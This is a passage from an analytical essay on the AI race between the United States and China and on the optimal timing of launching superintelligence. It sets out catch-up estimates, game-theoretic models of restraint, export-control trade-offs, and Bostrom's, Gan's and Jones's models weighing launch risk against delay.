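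### How quickly followers have caught up

So far, followers have stayed close. Most estimates compare the best closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, with the best *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run and many of which are Chinese. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag of open-weight models at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The lag for hacking ability was six to seven months in October 2025. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months this summer, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

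Other measurements put the followers further behind. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind and said the gap was widening, although The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that an independent index showed the gap holding steady. The choice of test seems to explain some of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, which developers can't train for.

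Scores can be even more misleading than dates. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported that in October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese model only 3 percent behind the best American one on a public benchmark, 81.1 points to 83.4. The next month, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put the gap at 28 percent on a broader index, 47 points to 65. In between, Anthropic had released a stronger model, and the index had added tests on which Chinese models do badly.

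In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 distinguishes a follower's lag, which is how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability, from the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present ability. A follower that lags by six months and progresses at half the leader's speed will need a year, and by then the leader will have advanced further. In an intelligence explosion, the two periods could differ greatly.

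The ranking of leading AI developers changes often. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July and ninth by September (The Korea Times, *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, 2026). Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts America's three leading developers with China's "rotating cast of dozens". A developer's lead may therefore be short-lived while its country's lead persists. A company that races to stay ahead of domestic rivals adds little to its country's security if several of them would have reached the same point soon afterwards.

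### What copying can and cannot do

Some of the catching up comes from *distillation*, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September, American security agencies accused Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale and, CyberScoop reports, called it a critical part of China's AI policy. Several leading Chinese developers deny that their progress depends on it.

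Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether copying can make up for having a tenth of the leader's computing power. Public knowledge helps, and several companies reproduced OpenAI's first reasoning model within months. But the leader can learn from its followers too, and a company that learns a new method still needs perhaps three months to train a model with it. Distillation, which uses one model to train another, helps more. When DeepSeek used its R1 model to train a model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the smaller model scored 72.6 percent on a hard mathematics contest, compared with R1's 79.8. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9. The essay's guess is that distillation has the same effect as multiplying a follower's computing power several times. If it triples that power, a tenfold disadvantage shrinks to about 3.3-fold.

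Distillation can't put a developer in the lead, and it depends on access to the leader's models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has argued that the copied abilities may not last as American companies get better at blocking distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A company might also keep its best models solely for its own research during an intelligence explosion. The recent record of catching up comes from a period when leaders sold access to nearly all their models, so it is weaker evidence of what would happen if they withheld their best ones.

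Spying might become harder too. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that once AI systems do the research, no human employees will know the secrets, so none can leak them. On this view, even a small country with a long enough head start could outgrow everyone else, unless others attacked it or cut off its trade. That seems too confident about computer security, because those systems would run on chips and networks that people and other AIs could attack. But the argument does show why evidence from ordinary industries may not settle whether an early lead in AI would last.

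### The case that adoption matters more

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studies three industrial revolutions and concludes that putting new general-purpose technologies to wide use mattered more to a country's rise than inventing them first. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economy by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through many industries. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake their country. The United States stayed ahead by adopting computers more widely, helped by universities that trained many software engineers.

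These changes took decades. If AI follows the same pattern, a lead of six months is almost irrelevant, and a government should spend its effort on training, electricity and helping ordinary firms to use AI. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* likewise calls a lead of a few months effectively meaningless in military terms, because armed forces take years to absorb AI.

Three cases are a small sample, and AI might not follow their pattern. Factories adopted electricity slowly because people had to learn new skills and rebuild their workplaces. AI that could replace skilled workers would supply the skills itself, but people would still have to rebuild their workplaces. Wide adoption also requires many chips. The Modern War Institute counts over 4,000 data centres in the United States and about 400 in China, but doubts that this advantage is as decisive as it looks.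 Ding's argument is strongest if AI changes the economy over decades, and is of little use if one developer's research speeds up a hundredfold within a year.

### How the horizon changes cooperation

Rivals who expect to deal with each other for a long time can restrain themselves out of self-interest. Game theorists illustrate this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two powers choose each year between restraint and racing. If both choose restraint, each gets 3 units of benefit. If one races alone, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. If both race, each gets 1.

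In a single year, racing is always better, whatever the other side does. But if the game continues, each power can threaten to race for ever after the other cheats. Let w be the weight of next year's benefits relative to this year's. Lasting restraint is worth 3 / (1 − w), while cheating brings 5 now and 1 a year afterwards, or 5 + w / (1 − w). Restraint is at least as good if

w ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

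The weight w is lower if the power discounts later benefits or if the contest may end. If a power weights next year at 0.95 and the contest has a yearly chance h of ending, w is 0.95 × (1 − h). Restraint then lasts as long as h is at most about 47 percent. If racing alone brings 10 units instead of 5, restraint requires w to be at least 7/9, so h can be at most about 18 percent.

If the arrival of transformative AI would end the contest, forecasts of it fall on both sides of these limits. Ord's distribution implies a yearly chance of about 4 percent over the next five years, and Kokotajlo's March distribution implies about 13 percent. Restraint could hold in either case. Christiano's one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year is too high for restraint if the temptation is 10, but not if it is 5. Anyone who puts the chance of the decisive system arriving next year above one half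 should expect restraint to fail at both levels of temptation. So believing that AI is near can itself make cooperation harder, even between powers that care a great deal about the future.

The calculation assumes that a power finds out about cheating after a year. Detection time makes an enormous difference to the highest yearly chance of an ending that restraint can survive:

| Time to detect cheating | Temptation 5 | Temptation 10 |
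|---|---|---|
| 1 month | over 99.9% | 95% |
| 1 year | 47% | 18% |
| 2 years | 26% | 7% |

Good inspections can therefore partly replace a long shared future in sustaining restraint. This gives governments that expect AI soon a strong reason to build ways of checking on each other, as well as a reason to race. This argument fails if one month of secret work is enough to win outright, because punishment would then come too late. The model also shows only that restraint is possible, since both sides will race if each expects the other to.

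The prisoner's dilemma may also be the wrong model. Suppose racing alone carried a 50 percent chance of a disaster that left both sides with a payoff of zero. The expected payoff from racing alone would fall from 5 to 2.5, less than the 3 from mutual restraint, so neither side would want to race if it trusted the other to hold back. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes this point and describes the contest over superintelligence as a trust dilemma. It argues that the assumptions people use to justify a race, such as that the winner could dominate everyone, also make the race likely to end in war or loss of control.

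### Formal models of an AI race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built the best-known model of how racing affects safety, in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI causes no disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest skill minus safety. Teams also differ in enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team is just as happy for another team to win, to 1, where it regards another team's victory as no better than a disaster.

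When two teams know each other's skill, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity between them. If it were any more careful, the other team would cut corners to overtake it. A lead of 0.2 with full enmity gives a safety level of 0.2, or an 80 percent chance of disaster. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level and lowers the chance of disaster to 60 percent. A larger lead makes the leader more careful, which supports the argument that a responsible developer should try to stay well ahead. But more teams usually make the race more dangerous, and so does greater enmity.

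Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger tends to rise when teams know more about each other's skill, because they can cut safety just enough to win. This complicates the case for inspections, which can reveal a rival's progress as well as whether it has kept its promises. Knowing that a rival has kept its promises supports restraint, but knowing that the rival is just behind encourages recklessness, so inspectors should ideally confirm compliance and reveal little else.

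*To Regulate or Not* (The Anh Han and co-authors, 2020) models a race among many developers who copy whichever strategy has done well. If someone can win supremacy soon, those who ignore safety win. If supremacy is far off, the outcome depends more on the risk of setbacks and of being caught. Regulation helps only under certain conditions. At intermediate levels of risk, what is best for a developer is bad for everyone else. When the risk is very high, developers have their own reasons for caution, and when it is very low, society may gain from speed.

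A more recent proposal would deter racing with threats. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that any state close to dominance through AI should expect rivals to sabotage its project, and that fear of this could keep every state from trying. Like the repeated game, this scheme needs rivals to notice in time, so it would work better against a visible build-up of data centres than against a software breakthrough that took a few weeks.

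### Export controls if AI comes early or late

Since October 2022 the United States has limited China's access to advanced chips. If transformative AI arrives soon, these controls help preserve an American lead when it matters most. If it arrives late, Ord warns, they may have backfired by pushing China to build its own chip industry.

Suppose, using invented figures, that export controls would cut Chinese computing power from 50 to 10 percent of America's if AI arrived in 2027, but raise it from 50 to 80 percent if AI arrived in 2035. The controls would widen America's lead by 40 points in the early case and narrow it by 30 in the late one. A government that wants the largest expected lead should keep them if it gives the early date a probability above 43 percent (30 / 70). But China was already trying to make its own chips before 2022, with a national fund from 2014 and the "Made in China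 2025" plan. If it would have reached 70 percent by 2035 without the controls, they would narrow the lead by only 10 points in the late case, and would be worth keeping if the early date's probability were above 20 percent.

American restrictions are slowing Chinese AI companies, but also pushing them toward domestic chips. The Commerce Department has tightened its rules on renting computing power to Chinese companies, and Zhipu AI has reportedly postponed releases for lack of chips. Tom's Hardware estimates that China's lag could grow to nine months, partly because American developers have also made it harder to train other models on the outputs of theirs, a technique called distillation. DeepSeek is adapting its software to Huawei's chips, and companies that switch have little reason to go back, even if Washington relaxes the rules. Epoch AI thinks the gap between the two countries is unlikely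 to narrow much in the next two to three years but is hard to predict after that, largely because China may catch up in chips.

### What the two governments are doing

American policy puts more weight on the next few years. The Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, calls for lighter regulation, faster data centre construction and exports of American AI to allies. When Kimi K3 topped a coding leaderboard this summer, the White House adviser David Sacks took it as evidence that the country could not risk slowing AI down with excessive regulation.

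China's policy looks more like Ding's advice. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70 percent uptake of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Chinese companies help AI spread by selling it cheaply and often giving models away. The downside is that the industry may not make a profit until 2030, according to a Bloomberg Intelligence warning reported by Mint, which also cites a count of over 1,100 Chinese language models. China is pursuing frontier AI too, and Epoch AI sees signs of a stronger push towards AGI in the country's latest five-year plan.

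Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* notes that neither government has explained what winning would mean. Holding the best model for six months, supplying most of the world's AI and gaining power over every rival are very different goals and justify very different risks.

### Whether to race

People who favour racing argue that someone will build the technology anyway, and that a careful winner is better than a careless or oppressive one. They also argue that a leader six months ahead could use some of that time for safety. Opponents reply that racing uses up that time and gives the rival a reason to speed up. Gardels warns in *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy* that the search for national advantage can threaten human survival.

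Whether a country should race depends partly on how good a rival's victory would be for the world. Suppose that racing raises the country's chance of winning from 50 to 80 percent but also raises the chance of a catastrophe for everyone from 5 to 15 percent. Count the country's own safe victory as 1, catastrophe as 0 and the rival's safe victory as v. The expected value of restraint is 0.95 × (0.5 + 0.5v), and that of racing is 0.85 × (0.8 + 0.2v), so racing is better if v is below about 0.67. Under these assumptions, someone who thinks the rival's victory would be half as good should favor racing, but someone who thinks it would be nearly as good should favor restraint.

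The disagreement over v is partly about values, such as how much political freedom matters, but v also depends on how long a victorious rival would stay ahead. A lead that disappears within a year does limited harm even in the wrong hands, which would bring v close to 1. If followers catch up quickly, as some people argue, the case for racing is weaker because winning is worth less and losing does less harm. The case for racing requires both a durable lead and a substantial improvement in the chance of winning. If the rival responded by racing just as hard, the chance might stay at 50 percent while the danger rose, and racing would then be worse than not racing at every value of v.

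### Policy for several futures

Nobody knows whether a lead would last, so one response is to plan for both possibilities. Sullivan and Feldman (2026) do this in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for Foreign Affairs, by asking three questions whose answers combine into eight possible worlds. Will AI progress towards superintelligence, or stall for a long time with uneven abilities? Are breakthroughs easy or hard to copy? Is China racing for the frontier or concentrating on adoption? The essay takes the American point of view, and Jake Sullivan was national security adviser to President Joe Biden.

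In the four worlds where superintelligence is possible, their advice is roughly this:

| Copying | China | American policy |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | Racing | Consider a wartime-style national project, tighten export controls to the limit, seek mutual restraint |
| Hard | Not racing | Protect the lead, slow down enough for safety to keep pace, share access with allies |
| Easy | Racing | Stay at the frontier for defence, prepare the country for attacks, work with China against rogue groups |
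| Easy | Not racing | Consider holding back, or use the brief lead to strengthen defences, and invest in robotics |

Sullivan and Feldman recommend steady research and long-term industrial policy instead of an emergency effort if three conditions hold: superintelligence isn't possible, copying is hard, and China is racing. They also expect policy to change which scenario occurs. Tighter chip controls make copying harder, for example, and China would probably start racing immediately if America reached superintelligence first.

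The value of export controls on chips depends on why copying is easy. Sullivan and Feldman consider the controls essentially useless if the reason is that China has good chips of its own, but the controls can still delay China if the reason is distillation or theft. Much of the public argument about whether China has "caught up" skips this question, which benchmark scores can't answer.

The essay recommends choosing one future as the main case and testing the plan against worse ones. A government still has to decide how likely each world is, and the framework doesn't include dates, which could change the advice considerably. A national project that takes four years to set up is useless if superintelligence arrives in two, and export controls that are right for 2028 may be wrong for 2035. A government with no confident forecast can start with measures that help in most of the eight worlds,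 such as protecting the best models from theft, training engineers, and learning how to verify an agreement before it needs one.

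## When to launch superintelligence, given its risks and benefits

A developer far enough ahead to set its own pace still has to decide when to launch. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might save many lives, so more people could die if it is delayed. But a failed launch could kill everyone. Nick Bostrom has written two papers about this trade-off, 23 years apart, and they give nearly opposite advice because they consider the interests of different groups of people.

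### Safety against ten million years of delay

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, begins with what humanity loses by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10^13 stars. If ten billion people could live around each, humanity would lose more than ten trillion potential lives for every second of delay.

Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than the speed of technological development, because galaxies last for billions of years and people can realistically change the date of space settlement by only years or decades. If the future lasts a billion years, one percent of it is ten million years. Someone who takes the impersonal view should therefore accept a ten-million-year delay to make losing the whole future one percentage point less likely.

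This comparison depends on the discount rate but not on the size of the future population. With a pure time preference of 1 percent a year, a one-percentage-point gain in safety would justify a delay of only about a year.

The 2003 paper already noted that the person-affecting view leads to a different conclusion. People alive now can benefit from advanced technology only if it arrives before they die, so someone who counts only their interests has to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk that these people will die of old age first.

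### Launching now or never

The 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out this second view. Suppose that the only choice is between launching now and never launching. If people have 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 after a successful launch, then a launch with a risk p of killing everyone raises life expectancy when

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any p below about 97 percent. If success would bring only 20 extra years, or 60 in all, the limit is one third.

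Discounting greatly lowers the first limit. At 3 percent a year, 1,400 expected years count as about 33 and 40 years as about 18, so the limit is 44 percent. With the smaller gain of 20 years, the limit is 15 percent.

People may also value their thousandth year less than their fiftieth. Bostrom observes that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. To allow for this, the paper borrows a curve from health economics, in which the value of a lifetime grows as its length to the power 0.74. Without discounting, using this curve lowers the limit only from 97 to 93 percent. But the curve also implies that people would accept a 40 percent chance of immediate death to double their remaining years. That seems reckless, so the curve probably understates how cautious people are.

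### When to stop waiting

The 97 percent limit is also a poor guide for a developer who can launch later. Let m0 be the yearly death rate before launch and m1 the rate after a successful launch. Lives of 40 and 1,400 years give an m0 of 0.025 and an m1 of about 0.0007. Let ρ (rho) be the discount rate, and q0 and q1 the quality of a year of life before and after launch. Safety work reduces the launch risk p at a rate s, so p falls by s·p a year.

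A successful launch is worth C = q1/(m1 + ρ) to each person alive to see it. Waiting slightly longer then has three effects, stated here per year of waiting:

- people live ordinary lives in the meantime, worth q0
- the launch becomes safer, which adds s·p × C
- some people die first and everyone gets the benefits later, which costs (m0 + ρ)(1 − p) × C

The developer should wait while the two gains exceed the cost. Setting them equal and dividing by C gives the rule for when to launch:

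s·p = (m0 + ρ)(1 − p) − (q0/q1)(m1 + ρ).

For an example that is not from Bostrom's tables, suppose that p starts at 20 percent and s is 25 percent a year, with no discounting and no change in the quality of life. At first, waiting raises the chance of a successful launch by 5 percentage points a year, while the loss from waiting is about 1.9 points a year. The developer should wait 3.3 years, until the risk has fallen to 8.8 percent and both sides of the rule equal 2.2 points a year.

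Even an infinitely valuable future wouldn't justify an immediate launch in this model. As C grows, the risk at which the developer should launch approaches (m0 + ρ)/(m0 + ρ + s), or 9.1 percent without discounting. Making the future more valuable has little effect beyond a certain point because a reckless launch can destroy that value.

### Why impatience can favour either delay or speed

In the same illustration, the best wait depends on the discount rate and on how good life becomes:

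| Discount rate | Life after launch equally good | Life after launch twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 3.3 years | 3.2 years |
| 3 percent | 3.7 years | 1.7 years |

If superintelligence only makes lives longer, an impatient person waits longer to launch it, because most of the benefits lie centuries away. If it also makes each year better, delay postpones a benefit people could enjoy immediately, so an impatient person launches sooner.

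Impatience starts to favour launching sooner when q1/q0 is greater than 1 + (m0 − m1)/s. In the illustration, life after launch needs to be only about 10 percent better than life before it, but it would have to be 3.4 times as good if safety improved at just 1 percent a year. An argument for speed based on impatience therefore also depends on how good life will be after launch and how fast safety research is moving.

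Bostrom gives waits for many combinations of initial risk and safety progress. These assume equal quality of life and no discounting, and the percentages on the left are the share of the remaining risk that a year of work removes:

| Safety progress per year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
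| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best wait before launch is short when safety work progresses very fast, because most of it is soon done. The best wait is also short when progress is very slow, unless the danger is extreme, because waiting reduces the risk too little to make up for the deaths in the meantime.

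The best launch date also differs from person to person. In the earlier illustration, someone with ten years left to live should want an immediate launch, while someone with sixty years left should want to wait 4.8 years. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, since people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. The view that a person who reaches about seventy has already had a full life would favour a later launch, because it gives more weight to the young, who could lose most of a normal lifespan if the launch failed. Bostrom rejects this view because people's lack of enthusiasm for very old age may come from illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure.

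### The same rule for humanity as a whole

The impersonal view can use almost the same rule. The death rate m0 becomes the yearly chance that some other catastrophe destroys civilisation, and the last term disappears, because another year of ordinary life is negligible beside the whole future. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* is built on this balance between improving safety and other dangers. With no discounting, an initial launch risk of 20 percent, and the assumption that a successful launch would end the other dangers, the best waits are:

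| Rate of safety progress | Person-affecting view | Impersonal view, other danger 0.1% a year | Impersonal view, other danger 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.3 years | 15.7 years | 6.6 years |
| 5% | Launch now | 46 years | 3.6 years |
| 1% | Launch now | 79 years | Launch now |

All of these waits are far shorter than ten million years. The 2003 figure is the delay that one percentage point of safety would be worth, and a developer needs to wait that long only if safety work is extraordinarily slow and civilisation faces hardly any other danger. The launch dates recommended under the two views differ most when safety research progresses slowly in an otherwise safe world. They are much closer together if humanity faces a 1 percent yearly chance of destroying itself by other means.

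### Hurrying to build it, then pausing

Bostrom advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching the capability quickly and then pausing before full deployment, because safety research should be most productive once the system exists. Researchers can then test it in controlled conditions and use its abilities in their work. Progress slows again once they have solved the easiest problems.

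In one of the paper's scenarios, AGI is five years away, and safety work cuts the risk by 5 percent a year until then. Once AGI exists, the work cuts risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years, then 25 percent for a year, 5 percent for five years, and 2 percent after that. The scenario assumes that life after launch is twice as good, that the discount rate is 3 percent, and that people value each extra year less than the one before. If the initial risk is 20 percent and nobody can change the arrival date, the best pause is about nine months. In this model, a decision-maker who could also speed up development should build AGI at once and then pause for 1.3 years.

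In this scenario, the slower plan launches about 4.5 years after the hurried one and lowers the risk at launch from 10.5 percent to 9.4 percent. But more than a tenth of the people alive at the earlier launch date would die of ordinary causes before the later one. The slower plan is therefore a bad choice if only existing people count, but an excellent one by the reasoning in *Astronomical Waste*.

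The advice works only if the initial risk is moderate. At an initial risk of 80 percent, the same scenario gives no reason to hurry, and the recommended pause is 2.2 years. The advice also depends on the assumed burst of safety progress. Bostrom explains why this burst is plausible but has no measurements of it. The model also assumes that hurrying only shortens the time for early safety work, but in practice developers in a hurry may also build a less safe system.

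A pause also has to be feasible. Bostrom thinks the most attractive option is for the leading developer to use up its own lead, since this needs no new regulator and ends when a rival catches up. But the paper puts the current lead at a few months, less than the 1.3 years the model recommends, so rivals would have to pause too. If they refused and the hurried developer launched immediately, the risk would be 20 percent, compared with 15.5 percent for a developer that took the full five years and also launched without a pause.

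A government could impose a pause instead, but the pause might exempt military projects or drive the work to less careful countries. An international ban might become permanent, and enforcing it could require a dangerous amount of surveillance and control. If chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, AI might advance explosively when the pause ended. A pause that came too early could discredit a later one. Bostrom says that, for such reasons, the analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself.

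The pause should also be shorter if nearly finished AI made the world more dangerous, for example by helping terrorists make biological weapons, because more people would die during the wait. An effective treatment for ageing would justify a longer pause, because people could wait decades for safer AI and still expect to be alive.

A developer can use tests to decide when to launch, instead of fixing the length of the pause in advance. In another version of the model, the initial risk is unknown and could be as low as 1 percent or as high as 99, and a system with risk r fails each test with probability r. A developer who uses the results launches early after repeated passes and late after repeated failures. In one scenario this brings the average launch forward from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly increases the risk, while in another it delays the launch from 3.9 years to 5.1 and reduces the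 risk. In both scenarios people are better off on average, provided that the developer will hold back a system that fails.

### What a pause buys if safety progress is uncertain

All these answers depend on the value of s, which nobody has measured. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks what a regulator could promise without knowing how productive safety research is. Gan considers two promises, one to keep the monthly danger below a ceiling and the other to delay development by no more than a year so that a rival doesn't take the lead.

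Its example takes its main numbers from the AI Futures Project. In it, AI goes from automating software engineering to surpassing the best human experts in 18 months, and humanity has a 75 percent chance of permanently losing control. Gan assumes that a one-year pause at the start would lower that chance to 40 percent. This requires a month of ordinary safety research to remove 8.3 percent of all later danger.

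The benefit of a pause depends heavily on how the developer uses its computing power during it. If it keeps the usual 5 percent on safety, 36 percent of the later danger remains after a year. If it uses all its chips to serve customers, about 60 percent remains. If it moves the chips that were training stronger models to safety research, about 11 percent remains. A law that only stopped companies from training new models could therefore waste most of the benefit.

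To meet the risk ceiling, the developer must cut the danger of the final model by a factor of about 57. If it used every chip for safety research, this would take 17 months at the assumed productivity. It has 30 months, counting the original 18 and the permitted year of delay. If research is less than 57 percent as productive as assumed, no plan can meet both the risk ceiling and the 30-month deadline.

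Gan also constructs a plan that works if research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. The developer spends the first year entirely on safety and then resumes its original schedule. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so it needs only an eighth of its chips, instead of half, to keep up the old pace and can use the rest for safety. Even at 69 percent productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services, including all of the value from the first two years.

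Someone who accepts the figures in this example should want a delay of more than a year, even on the person-affecting view. With lives of 40 and 1,400 years, no discounting, and a steady pace of research throughout, the reasoning behind the timing rule implies an initial pause of nearly four years, or about six and a half if safety research is half as productive. The one-year limit comes from fear of a rival, and the interests of people alive today would justify giving up a good deal to relax it.

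### Objections to counting only existing people

In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom considers Bostrom's paper a case for accelerating AI and finds that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Haggstrom was 58 at the time, so by Bostrom's narrow definition of self-interest, Haggstrom had reason to want an earlier launch than most people would. Bostrom acknowledges that people's preferences may not follow their narrow interests, since they disagree about the risks and care about others.

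One commenter on the LessWrong version of the paper objected that adding up years of life leaves out much of what people want, such as happy lives for their children, a world they can understand, and a world that doesn't end. Bostrom replied that the person-affecting view may be one part of a more complicated morality, worth examining separately. He added that people also want their parents to live, which favours speed, and that AI might help them understand the world better.

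Another commenter argued that the choice of view already determines the answer, and that earlier generations following the same reasoning would have risked humanity's future for a small chance of immortality. By that reasoning, people with 40 years left could have accepted a 25 percent risk of extinction to attempt a project they thought had a 1 percent chance of bringing 1,400-year lives. Anyone who thinks that would have been wrong must give some weight to people who didn't yet exist.

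Bostrom notes that p could also stand for the expected share of people who die. The basic calculation therefore doesn't distinguish an equal risk for everyone from the certain sacrifice of most people for a few, though the equal risk seems less unfair. A launch that was certain to kill 95 percent of humanity and gave the rest 1,400 years would raise average remaining life from 40 years to 70, but hardly anyone would approve of it.

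The discussion then turned to how much people care about future generations. One commenter thought they care little, citing falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which respondents asked in the plainest way did not judge extinction uniquely bad. A critic answered that governments plan for climate change over decades and for nuclear waste over centuries. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on people alive today and leave large debts to later generations.

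Both could be right, since people can care about the future without putting it above everything else. Suppose each person values humanity's survival, apart from their own, as much as 1,400 years of life. In the illustration with an initial risk of 20 percent, s at 25 percent and no discounting, the best wait then rises from 3.3 years to 5.9, if nothing else threatens humanity. So a fairly strong concern for humanity's future lengthens the best wait noticeably, but not by decades.

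### Whether bringing progress forward is good

Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay by Toby Ord, argues that the value of speeding up progress depends on what will eventually end humanity. Ord considers the effect of moving all progress, in technology, institutions and morals, ahead by one year. Arguments for speed often overlook this dependence and assume that progress is good and that it is better to have it sooner.

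If progress is sped up by a year and humanity's end comes on a fixed date, perhaps because of an asteroid, humanity skips one year at today's quality of life and gains one at the much higher final quality. If progress causes the end, for instance by leading to a weapon that anyone can use to destroy civilisation, the end also comes a year sooner, so humanity skips a year at today's quality and gets nothing in return. Ord compares this second case to skipping an early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer.

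Historical evidence that progress has improved people's lives can't settle whether the date of the end is fixed, and Ord doesn't try to settle it. But a decision doesn't require certainty about this. Let q be the quality of life now, Q the quality in the final year, and f the probability that the date is fixed. Advancing progress by a year gains Q − q if the date is fixed and loses q otherwise, so its expected value is f × Q − q. The advance is worthwhile if f is greater than q/Q. If life at the end would be ten times as good as now, a probability above 10 percent is enough.

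Ord's distinction helps explain why Bostrom's two papers have conflicting conclusions. Old age would kill a person at roughly the same time however fast AI advances, so developing a cure sooner can save that person's life. But the danger AI poses to humanity comes with the technology, so developing AI sooner also brings that danger forward.

The distinction applies less directly to a decision about one technology, because speeding up AI without speeding up safety research changes the order of advances as well as their timing. Ord suggests that if speeding up all progress turns out to be harmful, people should favour some kinds of progress over others, perhaps advancing institutions and morals while delaying some science and technology.

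### How much caution present people's interests support

*The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2023 paper by the economist Charles Jones, examines a different benefit of AI, which is making people richer. In its model, a planner chooses how long to use an AI that speeds up economic growth but brings a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best choice depends heavily on η, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer.

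For example, suppose that AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent risk of extinction each year, and that people today value a year of life at six times what they consume in a year. Growth and risk both end when the AI is switched off, and the planner wants the best combination of final living standards and survival.

With η at 1, the value of a year of life is 6 + ln(c), where c is consumption relative to today. Another year of AI adds 0.10 to this value and risks 1 percent of it, so the planner stops when the value reaches 10, which takes 40 years. Consumption is then 55 times today's level, and the chance of extinction along the way is 33 percent.

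With η at 2, the value of a year is 7 − 1/c, which stays below 7 however rich people become. The planner stops after only 4.5 years, having taken a 4.4 percent risk. People who are already comfortable have little reason to risk their lives for more consumption, even if they care nothing for later generations.

With η at 2, even unlimited wealth would justify a one-off extinction risk of at most 14 percent (1 − 6/7). If AI also doubled life expectancy, the limit would rise to 57 percent. The person-affecting case for taking large risks therefore depends much more on medicine than on economic growth, so it matters whether less dangerous, specialised AI could produce the medical advances first.

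Houlden (2024) summarizes Jones's paper and extends it by adding the option of pausing AI while safety improves. In August 2025, Houlden reported that an error in the code for the pause results had led it to plans that were better than similar ones but not the best overall. With the corrected code, pausing was optimal in some of the cases. This is a reason to distrust a single table of launch dates, particularly when good plans can differ greatly.

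A planner can also spend money to make AI safer. Jones discusses this in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, one of the papers behind the talk *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025). Jones points out that during the Covid-19 pandemic the United States gave up about 4 percent of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large.

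Standard estimates of the value of preventing a death justify large budgets for reducing AI risk. Suppose that preventing one expected death is worth $10 million, which is close to what American agencies assume, and that AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone within ten years. Halving that risk would be worth $50,000 to each American, or about 5.6 percent of output per person in each of the ten years. Removing only a tenth of the risk would be worth about 1.1 percent a year. Neither figure counts people not yet born.

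Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley make a similar argument about catastrophes in general in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023). They think standard cost-benefit analysis, based on what citizens would pay for their own safety, already supports much more spending on prevention than governments undertake. They also recommend it as a better basis for public policy than putting all possible future people first, which might demand sacrifices that citizens would never accept. Citizens have reason to support policies that protect them.

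Present people's interests support spending on safety more firmly than they support delay, because some of them would die during a delay. But better safety research can make delay worthwhile. Under the timing rule, with an initial risk of 20 percent and no discounting, a developer whose safety work reduces risk at a rate of 5 percent a year should launch at once, which gives each person an average of 1,120 more years of life. If more funding raised that rate to 25 percent, the developer should wait 3.3 years, and the average would rise to about 1,179.

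## Whether present actions have large and foreseeable effects on the far future

The impersonal view can justify waiting decades for a safer launch because it counts everyone who might live later. Philosophers dispute two assumptions behind this reasoning: that present choices will still make a difference thousands of years from now, and that people can tell today whether the difference will be good.

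### The case for strong longtermism

Strong longtermism is the view that, in the most important decisions people face today, the best options overall are also close to the best for the far future and do most of their good there. Greaves and MacAskill apply this view to how a society or a donor spends money and how a graduate chooses a career.

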